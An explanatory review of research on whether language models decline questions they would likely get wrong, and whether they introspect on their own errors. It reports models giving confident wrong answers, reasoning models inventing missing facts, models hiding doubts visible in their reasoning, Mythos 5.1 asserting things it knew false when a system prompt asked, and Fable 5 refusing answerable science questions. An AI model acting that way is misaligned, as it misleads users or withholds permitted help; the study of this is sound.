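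## Whether released models decline more often as questions get harder

Tests of released assistants can show whether they decline the questions they would probably get wrong. If they do, they should decline a larger share of questions as their chance of error rises, and the answers they still give should be right more often than if they had answered everything. These tests can't isolate the effect of any one reward used in training.

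### Reading the numbers together

Suppose a model faces 40 easy questions and 60 hard ones. If it had to answer them all, it would get 36 of the easy ones and 24 of the hard ones right. The table shows three ways it could behave with this same knowledge. In the second row, it declines 45 of the hard questions, 30 of which it would have got wrong. In the third, it declines three quarters of each group.

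| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy of the answers given | Wrong answers as a share of all replies that are not right | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 100% | 20 |
| Declines hard questions | 45 | 10 | 45 | 82% | 18% | 35 |
| Declines indiscriminately | 15 | 10 | 75 | 60% | 12% | 5 |

The last two versions make the same number of errors. The indiscriminate one looks better in the sixth column, which some leaderboards call the hallucination rate, although it declined 27 easy questions that it would have got right. The accuracy of the answers it gives shows the problem, because it stays at 60% when the model declines at random. Declining the questions it was likely to get wrong would have raised that accuracy.

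*Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) uses two measures that make the difference explicit. Let $D$ be the number of declined questions that the model would have got wrong, $B$ the number of declined questions that it would have got right, and $C$ the number of wrong answers it gave. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{D}{B+D},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{D}{C+D}$$

Both cautious versions have a recall of 75%, because each avoids 30 of the 40 possible errors. Precision is 67% for the selective version. For the indiscriminate version it is only 40%, the same as the model's error rate on all 100 questions.

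To find $B$ and $D$, a tester has to make the model answer the questions it declined. Kalai's team in effect did this when they had Gemini 3 Pro decline any question to which it had given two conflicting answers. The questions came from SimpleQA, a 2024 OpenAI test that marks replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The rule had a precision of about 66% and a recall of about 68%, far better than declining at random. But the researchers imposed this rule, and without it the model declined only about one question in 100.

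### Avoidance in the models of 2020 to 2023

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, found that models had become less likely to avoid questions beyond their ability. They compared OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA family, and the BLOOM family, built by an international group of researchers. Each family included models of several sizes, both base models and models "shaped up" by further training. The team gave them sums, anagrams, questions about geography and science, and tasks that involved rearranging information. Within each task, they ordered the questions by how hard people should find them, using the number of digits to carry for sums.

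The larger and more heavily trained models got more answers right but avoided fewer questions, and many of the answers they gave instead of avoiding were wrong. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, who leads a research group on AI and data, told Science Media Centre Spain that these models tended to give plausible but incorrect answers where earlier ones had avoided the question. As questions got harder, avoidance rarely rose faster than errors did, so users could not rely on a model to decline questions that were too hard for it.

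The result is limited as evidence about RLHF because only some of the later models had gone through it, while the BLOOM versions had only instruction tuning. Some of the early models' avoidance was also probably not caution, since a base model that follows a question with another question counts as avoiding it even though the model has not recognised the question as too hard.

The study also tested people. Schellaert told AlphaGalileo, a research news service, that users rely too much on models and cannot recognise wrong results at different levels of difficulty. If RLHF raters also fail to recognise wrong results, they would reward guessing.

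After the study, Zhou and colleagues published dozens of examples of newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attempting tasks beyond their ability. The examples, which the team describe as anecdotal, show that models still did this in late 2024, but not how often.

### Unanswerable questions and questions that are too hard

"What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" has an answer but is hard. Whether it is too hard depends on the model, and one that has learned about the Idaho hall should answer it. "In what year did the rodeo hall of fame open?" can't be answered until the user says which hall, and a careful reader can see this without knowing anything about rodeo or the model. As models learn more, they should therefore decline fewer questions of the first kind and just as many of the second.

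Unanswerable questions are convenient for testers because every model should decline them, so testers don't have to find out what a model would have answered. For the same reason, a model can do well on them without information about its own limits. It could also fail on them and still be good at recognising gaps in its knowledge.

*Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) covers both reasons for declining in one set of 2,900 multiple-choice questions. Anthropic separates them in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on testing published with the model. The card has different tests for invented facts and for questions that rest on a false premise.

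### Abstention after preference training and reasoning training

The largest study of unanswerable questions is by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*. The team, at Meta, combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 such questions and tested 20 models. The questions fall into six overlapping groups:

- questions with no known answer
- questions based on a false premise
- questions about events after the model's training data ends
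- questions that depend on personal opinion
- questions that leave out a necessary fact, such as how much of a drug to give a dog of unstated weight
- questions whose intent is unclear

The researchers counted a reply as an abstention if it said "I don't know", expressed doubt, asked for the missing information or pointed out the problem. Another language model classified the replies and agreed with human markers 88% of the time. The researchers used recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, as their main measure because the models seldom abstained on questions they should have answered.

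Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Model size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion. More accurate models were not reliably better at abstaining. Accuracy and abstention rose together on school mathematics problems with missing information, but more accurate models abstained less on questions about recent events.

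The team tested versions of Tülu 3 saved after each of its three training stages: instruction tuning, preference training and training with a correctness reward. Abstention tended to improve through the first two stages in most of the six groups of questions. The exception was questions that leave out a necessary fact, where abstention fell sharply during instruction tuning, possibly because the training data contained few such questions. The correctness reward then reduced abstention. In this family of models, preference training was not what discouraged models from declining.

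Kirichenko's team then compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the assistants they were made from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. The reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average, and they abstained less even in mathematics and science, where their accuracy had improved. When a question lacked necessary information, they often invented it and then solved the problem. Both had learned by imitating another model's written reasoning, so this comparison, unlike the Tülu one, doesn't test reinforcement learning directly.

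Letting s1.1 reason for longer, from 512 tokens up to 4,096, made it more accurate on answerable questions, but did not improve its abstention on one set of mathematics problems and worsened it on another. More reasoning had mixed effects with OpenAI's o1.

The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning that was missing from their final answers. When the judge could also see the reasoning, it found more abstentions, including more on questions that the models should have answered. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models internally understand whether a problem can be solved but fail to express this by abstaining. In both studies, the models failed to report something they had noticed about the question.

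These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since released several generations. Even in these older models, both ordinary and reasoning, a system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall without significantly increasing needless abstention. The researchers doubt that such a prompt fixes the underlying weakness.

### Factual tests that credit declining

Answerable questions are a better test of whether a model declines when it doesn't know the answer. The testing company Artificial Analysis built a set of them, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The questions cover business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, and models must answer from memory. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and a declined question 0, so by the threshold rule a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. Artificial Analysis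 (2025) published 600 questions, a tenth of the total, in November 2025 and kept the rest private.

The company reports each model's accuracy and its net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the percentage of wrong answers. The model declined the remaining questions or answered them only in part. Rounding makes these derived figures uncertain by about a percentage point. The rankings are undated, so the table dates them by the models they include.

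| Model | Ranking | Net score | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Wrong share of replies that are not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | First half of 2026 | 20 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Mid-2026 | 37 | 61% | 24% | 15% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | 43 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September or October 2026 | 43 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Late 2026, revised test | 67 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

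GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model in Artificial Analysis's ranking from the first half of 2026, but it came third on net score, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro (33) and Claude Opus 4.7 (26). When it didn't give a correct answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining.

Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, leads the current ranking on both accuracy and net score. The company revised the test in October by removing questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so Fable 5.2's lead over its predecessor is, if anything, larger than the scores show. The gain came from knowledge, since Fable 5.2 declined about as many questions as Fable 5.1 but got half as many wrong. When it did not have the right answer, it still gave a wrong one more often than it declined.

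By contrast, two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates in Artificial Analysis' late-2026 ranking, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Both rates are 4%, meaning that when Gemini 4 did not give a right answer, it gave a wrong one only 4% of the time. It must also have given fewer right answers than Fable 5.2, which has the top three net scores (67, 65 and 64) at different settings. With so few errors, Gemini 4 would have beaten the lowest of these scores if it had got more than about 66% of the questions right.

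In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined nearly every question. Gemini 4's low rate is unlikely to come from declining indiscriminately. If it got half of the questions right, it would have got 2% wrong and declined the rest, so 96% of the answers it gave would be right. Declining at random doesn't change that percentage, so if Gemini 4 had declined at random, it would have to know the answers to 96% of the questions, and the most accurate model in the ranking got only 79% right. Gemini 4 must have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong, though it may also have declined some it knew.

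The better model depends on the penalty for an error. Fable 5.2 scores higher when the penalty is 1 point. At a penalty of 3 points, its score would fall from 67 to 43, and Gemini 4 would beat it by getting half of the questions right.

OpenAI's models fall somewhere between. GPT-6 Astra led the ranking from September or October 2026 with a net score of 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1. Its accuracy was at most 65%, so it reached that score with fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones than Fable 5.1. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November and is not among the top three entries in the late-2026 ranking on net score, accuracy or hallucination rate. *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, reported developers' complaints that GPT-6.2 hallucinated more, but such complaints do not show whether a model knows less or guesses more.

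### What Anthropic's own tests add

Anthropic sells its strongest model in two forms, Fable and Mythos, and Mythos has fewer safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) reports a net score of 0.57 for Mythos 5.1, or 57 on the scale used above, on the public AA-Omniscience questions. This was slightly below Mythos 5's score, but the difference was within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones.

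The independent scores for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 show the same change. Fable 5.1 declined about 4 fewer questions in 100, and got about 2 more right and 2 more wrong. If those were questions that Fable 5 had declined, Fable 5.1 got half of them right, whereas Fable 5 got three quarters of the questions it answered right. That would mean Fable 5 declined harder questions than average, as it should. But the differences are barely larger than the rounding, and Fable 5.1 may also have known more.

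About half of the extra answers were right, so the net score did not change, but a user who minds wrong answers more than unanswered questions would prefer the older model.

Anthropic's figure of 57 is 14 points higher than the independent one for the same underlying model. Differences in safeguards, settings or marking could each explain the gap. The choice of questions probably doesn't, because Artificial Analysis found that the public and private questions in the revised test gave almost identical scores across 86 models. A gap this large makes scores from different testers a poor basis for comparing how readily two models decline.

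Tests of short facts also leave out much of what people ask. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's assessment of how Mythos 5.2 helped teams of scientists with difficult biology tasks. The assessment found the model highly capable at reviewing literature but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", as it overestimated how new a minor variation on existing work was. Judgements of novelty have no answer key, so a leaderboard would not easily show this mistake.

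### Other reasons for declining

A refusal does not always reflect doubt, because Fable 5's safeguards block some questions about biology and computer security whether or not the model could answer them correctly. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on a difficult academic exam. On a test of graduate-level science, it scored 93% when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions it refused, and 56% when refusals counted as failures. Artificial Analysis also uses a fallback model when it tests Fable 5, so its scores for Fable 5 may include some of that model's answers.

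A system prompt also raised abstention in Kirichenko's experiments without further training, and a company can change its prompt at any time. Mythos 5.1 followed system prompt instructions to assert things it had identified as false more readily than earlier Claude models did. An assistant with a search tool can look up the Idaho hall instead of declining, so its behaviour on a test without search may differ a good deal from what its users see.

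An outsider also cannot tell which part of training produced the behaviour. Anthropic's September card describes "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" and says that paid workers help by choosing between responses, but it does not say how much of the training used those choices or whether any of it rewarded declining. Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences in the account of training published with the 5.2 models. Mythos 5.1 might decline less than Mythos 5 because raters preferred responses that gave an answer, because a correctness reward gave no credit for "I don't know", or because it could answer more questions correctly and its greater confidence was justified.

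## What would count as introspective access

A model might decline questions it is likely to get wrong because it has information about its own state, or because it has learned which questions tend to be hard. Researchers usually call the first ability introspection, but they disagree about what it requires. Some accept any accurate self-report caused by the model's internal state. Others also require the model to report on itself more accurately than an outsider with the same evidence could.

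### A report caused by the state it describes

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a permissive definition, under which a model's report about itself counts as introspective if it is accurate and the state or mechanism it describes helped cause it. The report should also depend on what is happening inside the model at the time.

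Comșa and Shanahan illustrate the definition with two versions of Google's Gemini. One wrote a short poem about elephants, described its creative process, and claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times". The model could not read aloud, so it was probably imitating how people describe writing. They do not count this as introspection.

In the other example, Gemini wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged whether its sampling temperature was high or low. At a low temperature it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered "LOW". At a high temperature it wrote a much stranger sentence and answered "HIGH". These reports meet the definition because the temperature affected the judgement through the sentence, even though Gemini can't read the setting directly. Comșa and Shanahan would also count a model that privately wrote several answers to a question, saw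 that they disagreed and reported doubt.

### Doing better than an outsider

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* objects that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and later shows them the thermometer. If the person reads it and correctly reports a fever, their body temperature has caused an accurate report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer just as well.

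For introspective access, the paper requires the model to learn about its internal states more reliably than an outsider with no special knowledge of the situation could, using the same amount of computation or less. The model's reports may still contain errors. An outsider may even be able to get the same information with more computation, for example by analysing the network's activations.

The researchers then repeated the temperature test with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures). The prompt asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one, or just a sentence. The researchers ran each of the nine prompts three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, which gave 567 sentences per model. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after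 a factual sentence, whatever the real setting.

A second study used only the sentences written at temperatures up to 0.5 or from 1.5 upwards, so guessing would be right about half the time. It compared three conditions:

- In self-reflection, a model wrote a sentence and judged its own temperature in the same reply.
- In within-model prediction, the same model judged the sentence afterwards, from the prompt and the sentence alone.
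- In across-model prediction, a different model judged it from the same prompt and sentence.

Models were no more accurate than guessing, and they did no better in self-reflection than in across-model prediction. A model with private information about its temperature should have done best in self-reflection.

This is weak evidence against privileged access in general, because neither the model nor the outsiders could do the task. The result also counts against the permissive definition's example, since reports no more accurate than guesses do not meet its accuracy condition. Temperature is also hard for a model to detect, because it changes how the program picks a word after the network has computed the probabilities. The network may have no trace of it except the words already chosen, but a conflict between two candidate answers is present in the network's probabilities.

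### Training models to predict themselves

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) defined introspection as gaining knowledge that comes from internal states and is not contained in or derived from training data. Their 2025 version rules out derivation from training data but does not specify where the knowledge must come from. In principle, a model passes their test if it correctly reports a fact about itself that a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not report.

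The facts in their experiments were about how a model would respond to a prompt. For example, a model might complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". The researchers asked what the second character of its response would be, and it had to answer "u" without first writing the completion. They trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained other models on the same number of examples of that model's behaviour. They then tested them all on new kinds of task.

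Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More training data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. For GPT-3.5, however, the advantage was less than one percentage point.

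After GPT-4o had learned to predict its own behaviour, the team also changed that behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no new questions about what the model would do. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old 21.7% of the time. If the model had relied on a fixed record of its past behaviour, its predictions would not have shifted this way.

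Binder's team suggest that the models simulate their own answer internally and then report a property of it. A sceptic in *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suspects that the models simply learn in training to treat "What would be the third letter of your response?" as "What is the third letter of the answer?". Either way, a model has an advantage in predicting itself because it starts from its own answer.

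That advantage need not help a model recognise its errors. A model that wrongly places the rodeo hall of fame in Wyoming could correctly predict that it will say "Wyoming" without any sign that the answer is wrong. Predicting how its answers would vary would be more useful, because a model that can tell its answers would be split between Idaho and Wyoming has at least some basis for doubt. On one set of animal questions, self-prediction training reduced the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual response frequencies from 23.0 to 8.7, while training on another model's behaviour reduced it only to 21.3.

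### Judgements about language

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for the same advantage in models without special training. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so its preference between sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$ is directly measurable:

$$\Delta\text{Direct}=\log P(S_1)-\log P(S_2)$$

The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English, and measured its preference between the two possible replies in the same way ($\Delta\text{Meta}$). If a model can introspect, its $\Delta\text{Meta}$ should match its own $\Delta\text{Direct}$ more closely than the $\Delta\text{Direct}$ of another, very similar model.

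The researchers tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, and analysed 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. The models judged grammar well by both methods, but the correlation between the two sets of results never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. Similar models predicted each other better than dissimilar ones did. Once the researchers allowed for this similarity, a model had no extra advantage in predicting itself. The result was the same when models chose the next word in a text, including nonsense texts with no correct answer.

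Song and colleagues suggest two reasons why Binder's team found an advantage. Binder's models had special training in self-prediction, and the comparison did not control for how similar the models were. GPT-4o might predict Llama badly because the two models work differently, whether or not Llama has any insight into itself. However, controlling for similarity can make privileged access harder to detect, because if two models have almost the same preferences, a report that accurately describes one will also describe the other.

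Later work is also divided. *Me, Myself, and π* reports that leading models predict their own behaviour better than their peers do. Guo, Ruis and colleagues, in *Introspective Coupling*, found that models trained to explain a similar model's predictions often described their own behaviour more faithfully than that model's. In contrast, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 predicted models' behaviour better than the models themselves did. Given the same records of the models' past behaviour, its predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with what they did, compared with 0.19 for the models' own predictions.

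### Changing the internal state

A more direct test of causation is to change a model's internal state and see whether its report changes. Lindsey (2026) did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* with a method called concept injection. For example, Lindsey subtracted a Claude model's activations on a control text from its activations on text in capital letters to get a pattern for "all caps". Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

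At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. They reported an injected thought before writing anything that could have revealed the concept to them, so the information must have come from inside the network. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed and may have made up some of the details they added.

Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness:

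- **Accuracy:** the report correctly describes the state.
- **Grounding:** the report would change if the state changed.
- **Internality:** the model does not infer the state from its own written output.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model internally registers a fact about its state, such as "I am having a thought about love", instead of simply being pushed to write "love".

The third criterion excludes Gemini's temperature reports, because Gemini inferred the temperature from its sentence. Lindsey did not directly demonstrate the fourth.

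Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question how much the experiment shows. They added a condition in which the prompt alone pushed a model towards a concept, with no change to its activations. Four open models often mistook this for an injection, so they may have been detecting something unusual rather than a change to their activations.

Singh's team also argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection in a strong sense. A system could follow a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever its activations pass a certain size, and the output could be accurate without the system representing anything about itself. They therefore require second-order computation, in which the model forms representations about the representations it uses for the task.

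Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, traced how an injected change reaches the answer. They added a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or made no change, and asked three open models to name the position or answer "none". The models named the right position in 44% to 66% of injected trials, compared with 10% for guessing. Their accuracy was this high partly because the researchers used concepts that each model had located well in earlier tests.

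Two groups of attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, were mainly responsible for the models' answers. "Gate" heads influenced whether the models reported a change, and "router" heads influenced which position they named. When the researchers gave the gate heads the values from a run without an injection, the models mostly answered "none", even if the router heads still had the values from an injected run. Information about an internal change can therefore be present in the network without affecting the answer.

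A signal of likely error could be blocked in the same way, but neither Lindsey nor Zou and colleagues tested whether models could judge their own answers. An injected concept is an artificial disturbance and may be much easier to detect than ordinary uncertainty. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) found that a simple classifier could locate an injection 98% of the time in a model that had barely begun pretraining, when the model's own answers were still at chance. They warn that a model that can locate injections may not be able to assess how reliable its answers are.

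In the injection experiments by Rubin and colleagues, a base model located injections correctly in up to 90% of trials by the end of its training on text, so it did not need RLHF to report this kind of change. Post-training can still affect whether a model makes such reports. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in Lindsey's exercises, and versions trained to avoid refusals did better.

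### Three reasons for doubt

Suppose that three models each respond to a question with "I don't have a firm answer", and that this is true of all three. The first doubts every question that contains a rare name. The second has learned from its marks in training that it is weak at chemistry, and the question is about chemistry. The third doubts because two candidate answers have similar probabilities in its network. The definitions treat them differently:

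| Reason for the doubt | Caused by the state it describes (Comșa and Shanahan) | Better than an outsider (*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*) | Accurate, grounded and internal (Lindsey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare name | No | No | No |
| Known weakness in chemistry | No | No, if the outsider has the same record | No |
| Conflicting candidate answers | Yes | Yes, if the outsider can't detect the conflict as cheaply | Yes |

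The first model would give the same reply even if it could answer the question reliably, so its lack of a firm answer does not cause its report. An outsider could also notice that the name is rare. But if the model had written "I find this name unfamiliar", Comșa and Shanahan might accept the report, because the report would then describe the state that caused it.

In the second case, the model's weakness did contribute to its report, since it led to low marks and training on those marks taught the model to express doubt. But Comșa and Shanahan require the report to depend on the model's activity when it makes the report. If someone taught the model chemistry without also correcting how it reports its confidence, it would still express doubt about questions it could now answer.

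Whether the chemistry model beats an outsider depends on what the outsider may know. The stricter definition refers to a third party "without special knowledge of the situation", and a record of the model's chemistry marks might count as special knowledge. Binder's test avoids this uncertainty by giving the outsider the model's training data, and the chemistry model fails that test.

The third model passes most clearly, because its doubt would disappear if one candidate answer became dominant. An outsider could detect the same conflict by asking the question ten times, but that would take more computation. If the conflict is obvious from the question, as when most models confuse the same two states, an outsider could predict it with no more computation than the model uses, and the model would fail the stricter definition. It would also fail if it wrote out several answers and compared them,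 since an outsider could read those answers too. Comșa and Shanahan would still accept it. None of this shows whether the model meets Singh's condition, because the similar probabilities might make it hedge even if it doesn't represent the conflict as a fact about itself.

Meeting a definition of introspection does not make a model better at recognising its errors. The first two models could flag many wrong answers if they really do make more errors on rare names and chemistry. The third would miss any error where its network strongly favours one wrong answer, such as a common misconception.

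### The feeling of knowing in people

People sometimes can't recall an answer but feel that they would recognise it, which psychologists call the feeling of knowing. Direct-access accounts hold that this feeling comes from the stored memory itself, which people can detect even when they can't retrieve it. Asher Koriat argued instead that people base the feeling on cues, such as how familiar the question seems and how much comes to mind when they try to answer. Singh and colleagues cite Koriat's work as a reason to be careful with models, because apparent insight into one's own memory can come from shallow cues.

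The accounts make different predictions when the cues are misleading. Someone who has never heard of Idaho's rodeo hall of fame may know a lot about rodeo in Wyoming. If Koriat is right, that knowledge could give them a strong feeling of knowing when they are asked about the Idaho hall. They should have no such feeling on a direct-access account, because they have no memory of the answer to detect.

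If people rely on cues, the stricter definition may seem to require more of models than people can manage. Comșa and Shanahan's definition avoids this problem and fits theories on which people understand their own minds much as they understand other people's.

However, the stricter definition doesn't require direct access. It compares how reliable two sources of information are, and an inference can be more reliable than an outsider's guess if it uses cues that the outsider lacks. For example, the question itself doesn't show how familiar it seems to someone or what comes to mind when they hear it. A person can therefore meet the stricter definition even if Koriat is right, and so can a model whose doubt comes from a conflict between its candidate answers.

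People would fail the same test if they relied on public cues, for example by doubting every question with a rare name in it. They may also fail it when explaining their own behaviour. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often do this no better than an onlooker could. Some human abilities can therefore meet the definition while others don't, just as the three models differ.

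The objection is stronger against Singh's requirement of second-order computation. If a feeling of knowing is a direct response to familiarity, it might not involve any representation of one's own memory. Singh's team acknowledge that research on this kind of self-monitoring in humans has produced largely negative results, which they treat as a reason to require strong evidence from models too.

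## Whether a model predicts its own errors better than another model can

To meet the stricter definition of introspection, a model must judge itself better than an outsider with the same evidence could. Researchers have tested this for errors by recording which questions a model, A, answers correctly, then training both A and a second model, B, to predict A's results on new questions. Both models can use signs that a question is hard, and both are trained on A's past results. If A still makes better predictions, its network probably contains information about its own answers that B's lacks.

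In practice, the predictions come from a copy of model A with extra training, or from a small classifier that reads A's activations. A good result therefore shows that the network contains the information, but not that the original assistant would use it when talking to a user.

One comparison isn't enough, because B might be the better predictor whatever model it is predicting. Researchers therefore test both models on B's results as well. Let $S_{A\to B}$ be the AUROC when A predicts B's results, and so on for the other pairings. The average advantage of predicting oneself is

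$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_{A\to A}-S_{B\to A})+(S_{B\to B}-S_{A\to B})\big]$$

Suppose that A scores 0.70 when predicting either model's results and B scores 0.74. A's score on its own results is then 0.04 lower than B's score on them, and B's score on its own results is 0.04 higher than A's. These differences average to zero, as they should when B is simply the better predictor.

### How well P(IK) transfers

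Kadavath and colleagues trained their P(IK) predictor on TriviaQA, using 30 sampled answers per question. They adjusted the whole network along with the extra output. They tested their largest model on new trivia questions and on other tasks. They also trained a version on four of the tasks: trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python programming.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on four tasks |
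|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The LAMBADA task is to predict the last word of a passage. The trivia-trained model gave a low P(IK) to nearly all of these passages, and its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%. It ranked arithmetic questions very well, perhaps because some sums are obviously harder than others. Training on four tasks improved every score, even on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that neither version had trained on.

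P(IK) also generally rose when the researchers gave the model part of a correct solution to a GSM8K problem as a hint, and rose further as they revealed more. Hints that led to a wrong answer raised it less, and hints from a different problem lowered it. However, a second model that read the same hints could make the same adjustments, so these results don't show that the first model was using information about its own state.

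### Two models with different training text

To find out whether P(IK) measured more than general difficulty, Kadavath's team compared two base models with the same architecture and 12 billion parameters each. Model A had trained on four repetitions of a high-quality collection of text, and Model B on one copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. After training each model to predict its own TriviaQA results, the team looked at the 650 test questions that only A got right and the 826 that only B got right.

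| Test questions | Average P(IK) from A | Average P(IK) from B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A answered correctly | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B answered correctly | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave a higher average P(IK) to the questions that only it got right than to those that only the other model got right. If P(IK) reflected only a measure of difficulty that both models shared, both would have given the higher average to the same group of questions. But the differences were small, and neither model's average reached 50% even on the questions that only it got right.

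Track record could also explain the pattern, because each model had learned only from its own results. For example, if B's web text covered more sport, B would have done better on sports questions in training, and any model trained on those results could learn this.

In a second experiment, the team removed this explanation by training a copy of each model on each set of results. B predicted its own results better than A predicted them, with an AUROC of 0.872 compared with 0.846. The two models predicted A's results equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863. The researchers called these findings "mixed but encouraging".

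### Llama and Qwen predict each other

*Generalized Correctness Models*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, includes the same kind of swap with newer and larger models. A team led from the University of North Carolina used about 10,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to train Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict, from the question alone, whether they or the other model would answer correctly. On about 3,500 new questions, Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

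These percentages are less informative than they look. Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so a predictor that always guessed "right" would do about as well as either model. AUROC is a better guide, because always guessing "right" would score only 0.5. Llama scored 0.747 when predicting its own results and Qwen scored 0.753 when predicting Llama's, so both did better than chance, but Llama had no advantage.

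The table shows this comparison with two others by the same team and Kadavath's pair. In every case, the predictor saw only the question.

| Target model | Other model | AUROC, target predicts itself | AUROC, other model predicts target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath's A | Kadavath's B | 0.863 | 0.863 | 0.000 |
| Kadavath's B | Kadavath's A | 0.872 | 0.846 | +0.026 |
| Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | 0.747 | 0.753 | −0.006 |
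| Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3 70B | 0.763 | 0.732 | +0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.728 | 0.703 | +0.025 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.730 | 0.737 | −0.007 |
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.756 | 0.714 | +0.042 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B | 0.719 | 0.751 | −0.032 |

The North Carolina team concluded that models have no consistent advantage in predicting their own results. In each of the team's three pairs, one model was better at predicting both models' results, which accounts for most of the differences. However, its lead was always slightly larger on its own results. The formula above gives an average advantage of 0.005 to 0.013 for each of the four pairs. An effect this small could be noise, since Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.719 at predicting its own results in one comparison and 0.730 in another.

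### Learning from many models' results

The same team also trained one copy of Qwen3 8B on the results of eight models. Each training example contained a question, the name of the model that answered, its full answer and whether the answer was right. For comparison, they trained eight copies of Qwen3 8B, each on one model's results.

The combined predictor had a higher AUROC than the separate copies for all eight models, averaging 0.866 compared with 0.825. For Phi-3-mini, whose results it was not trained on, its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own results.

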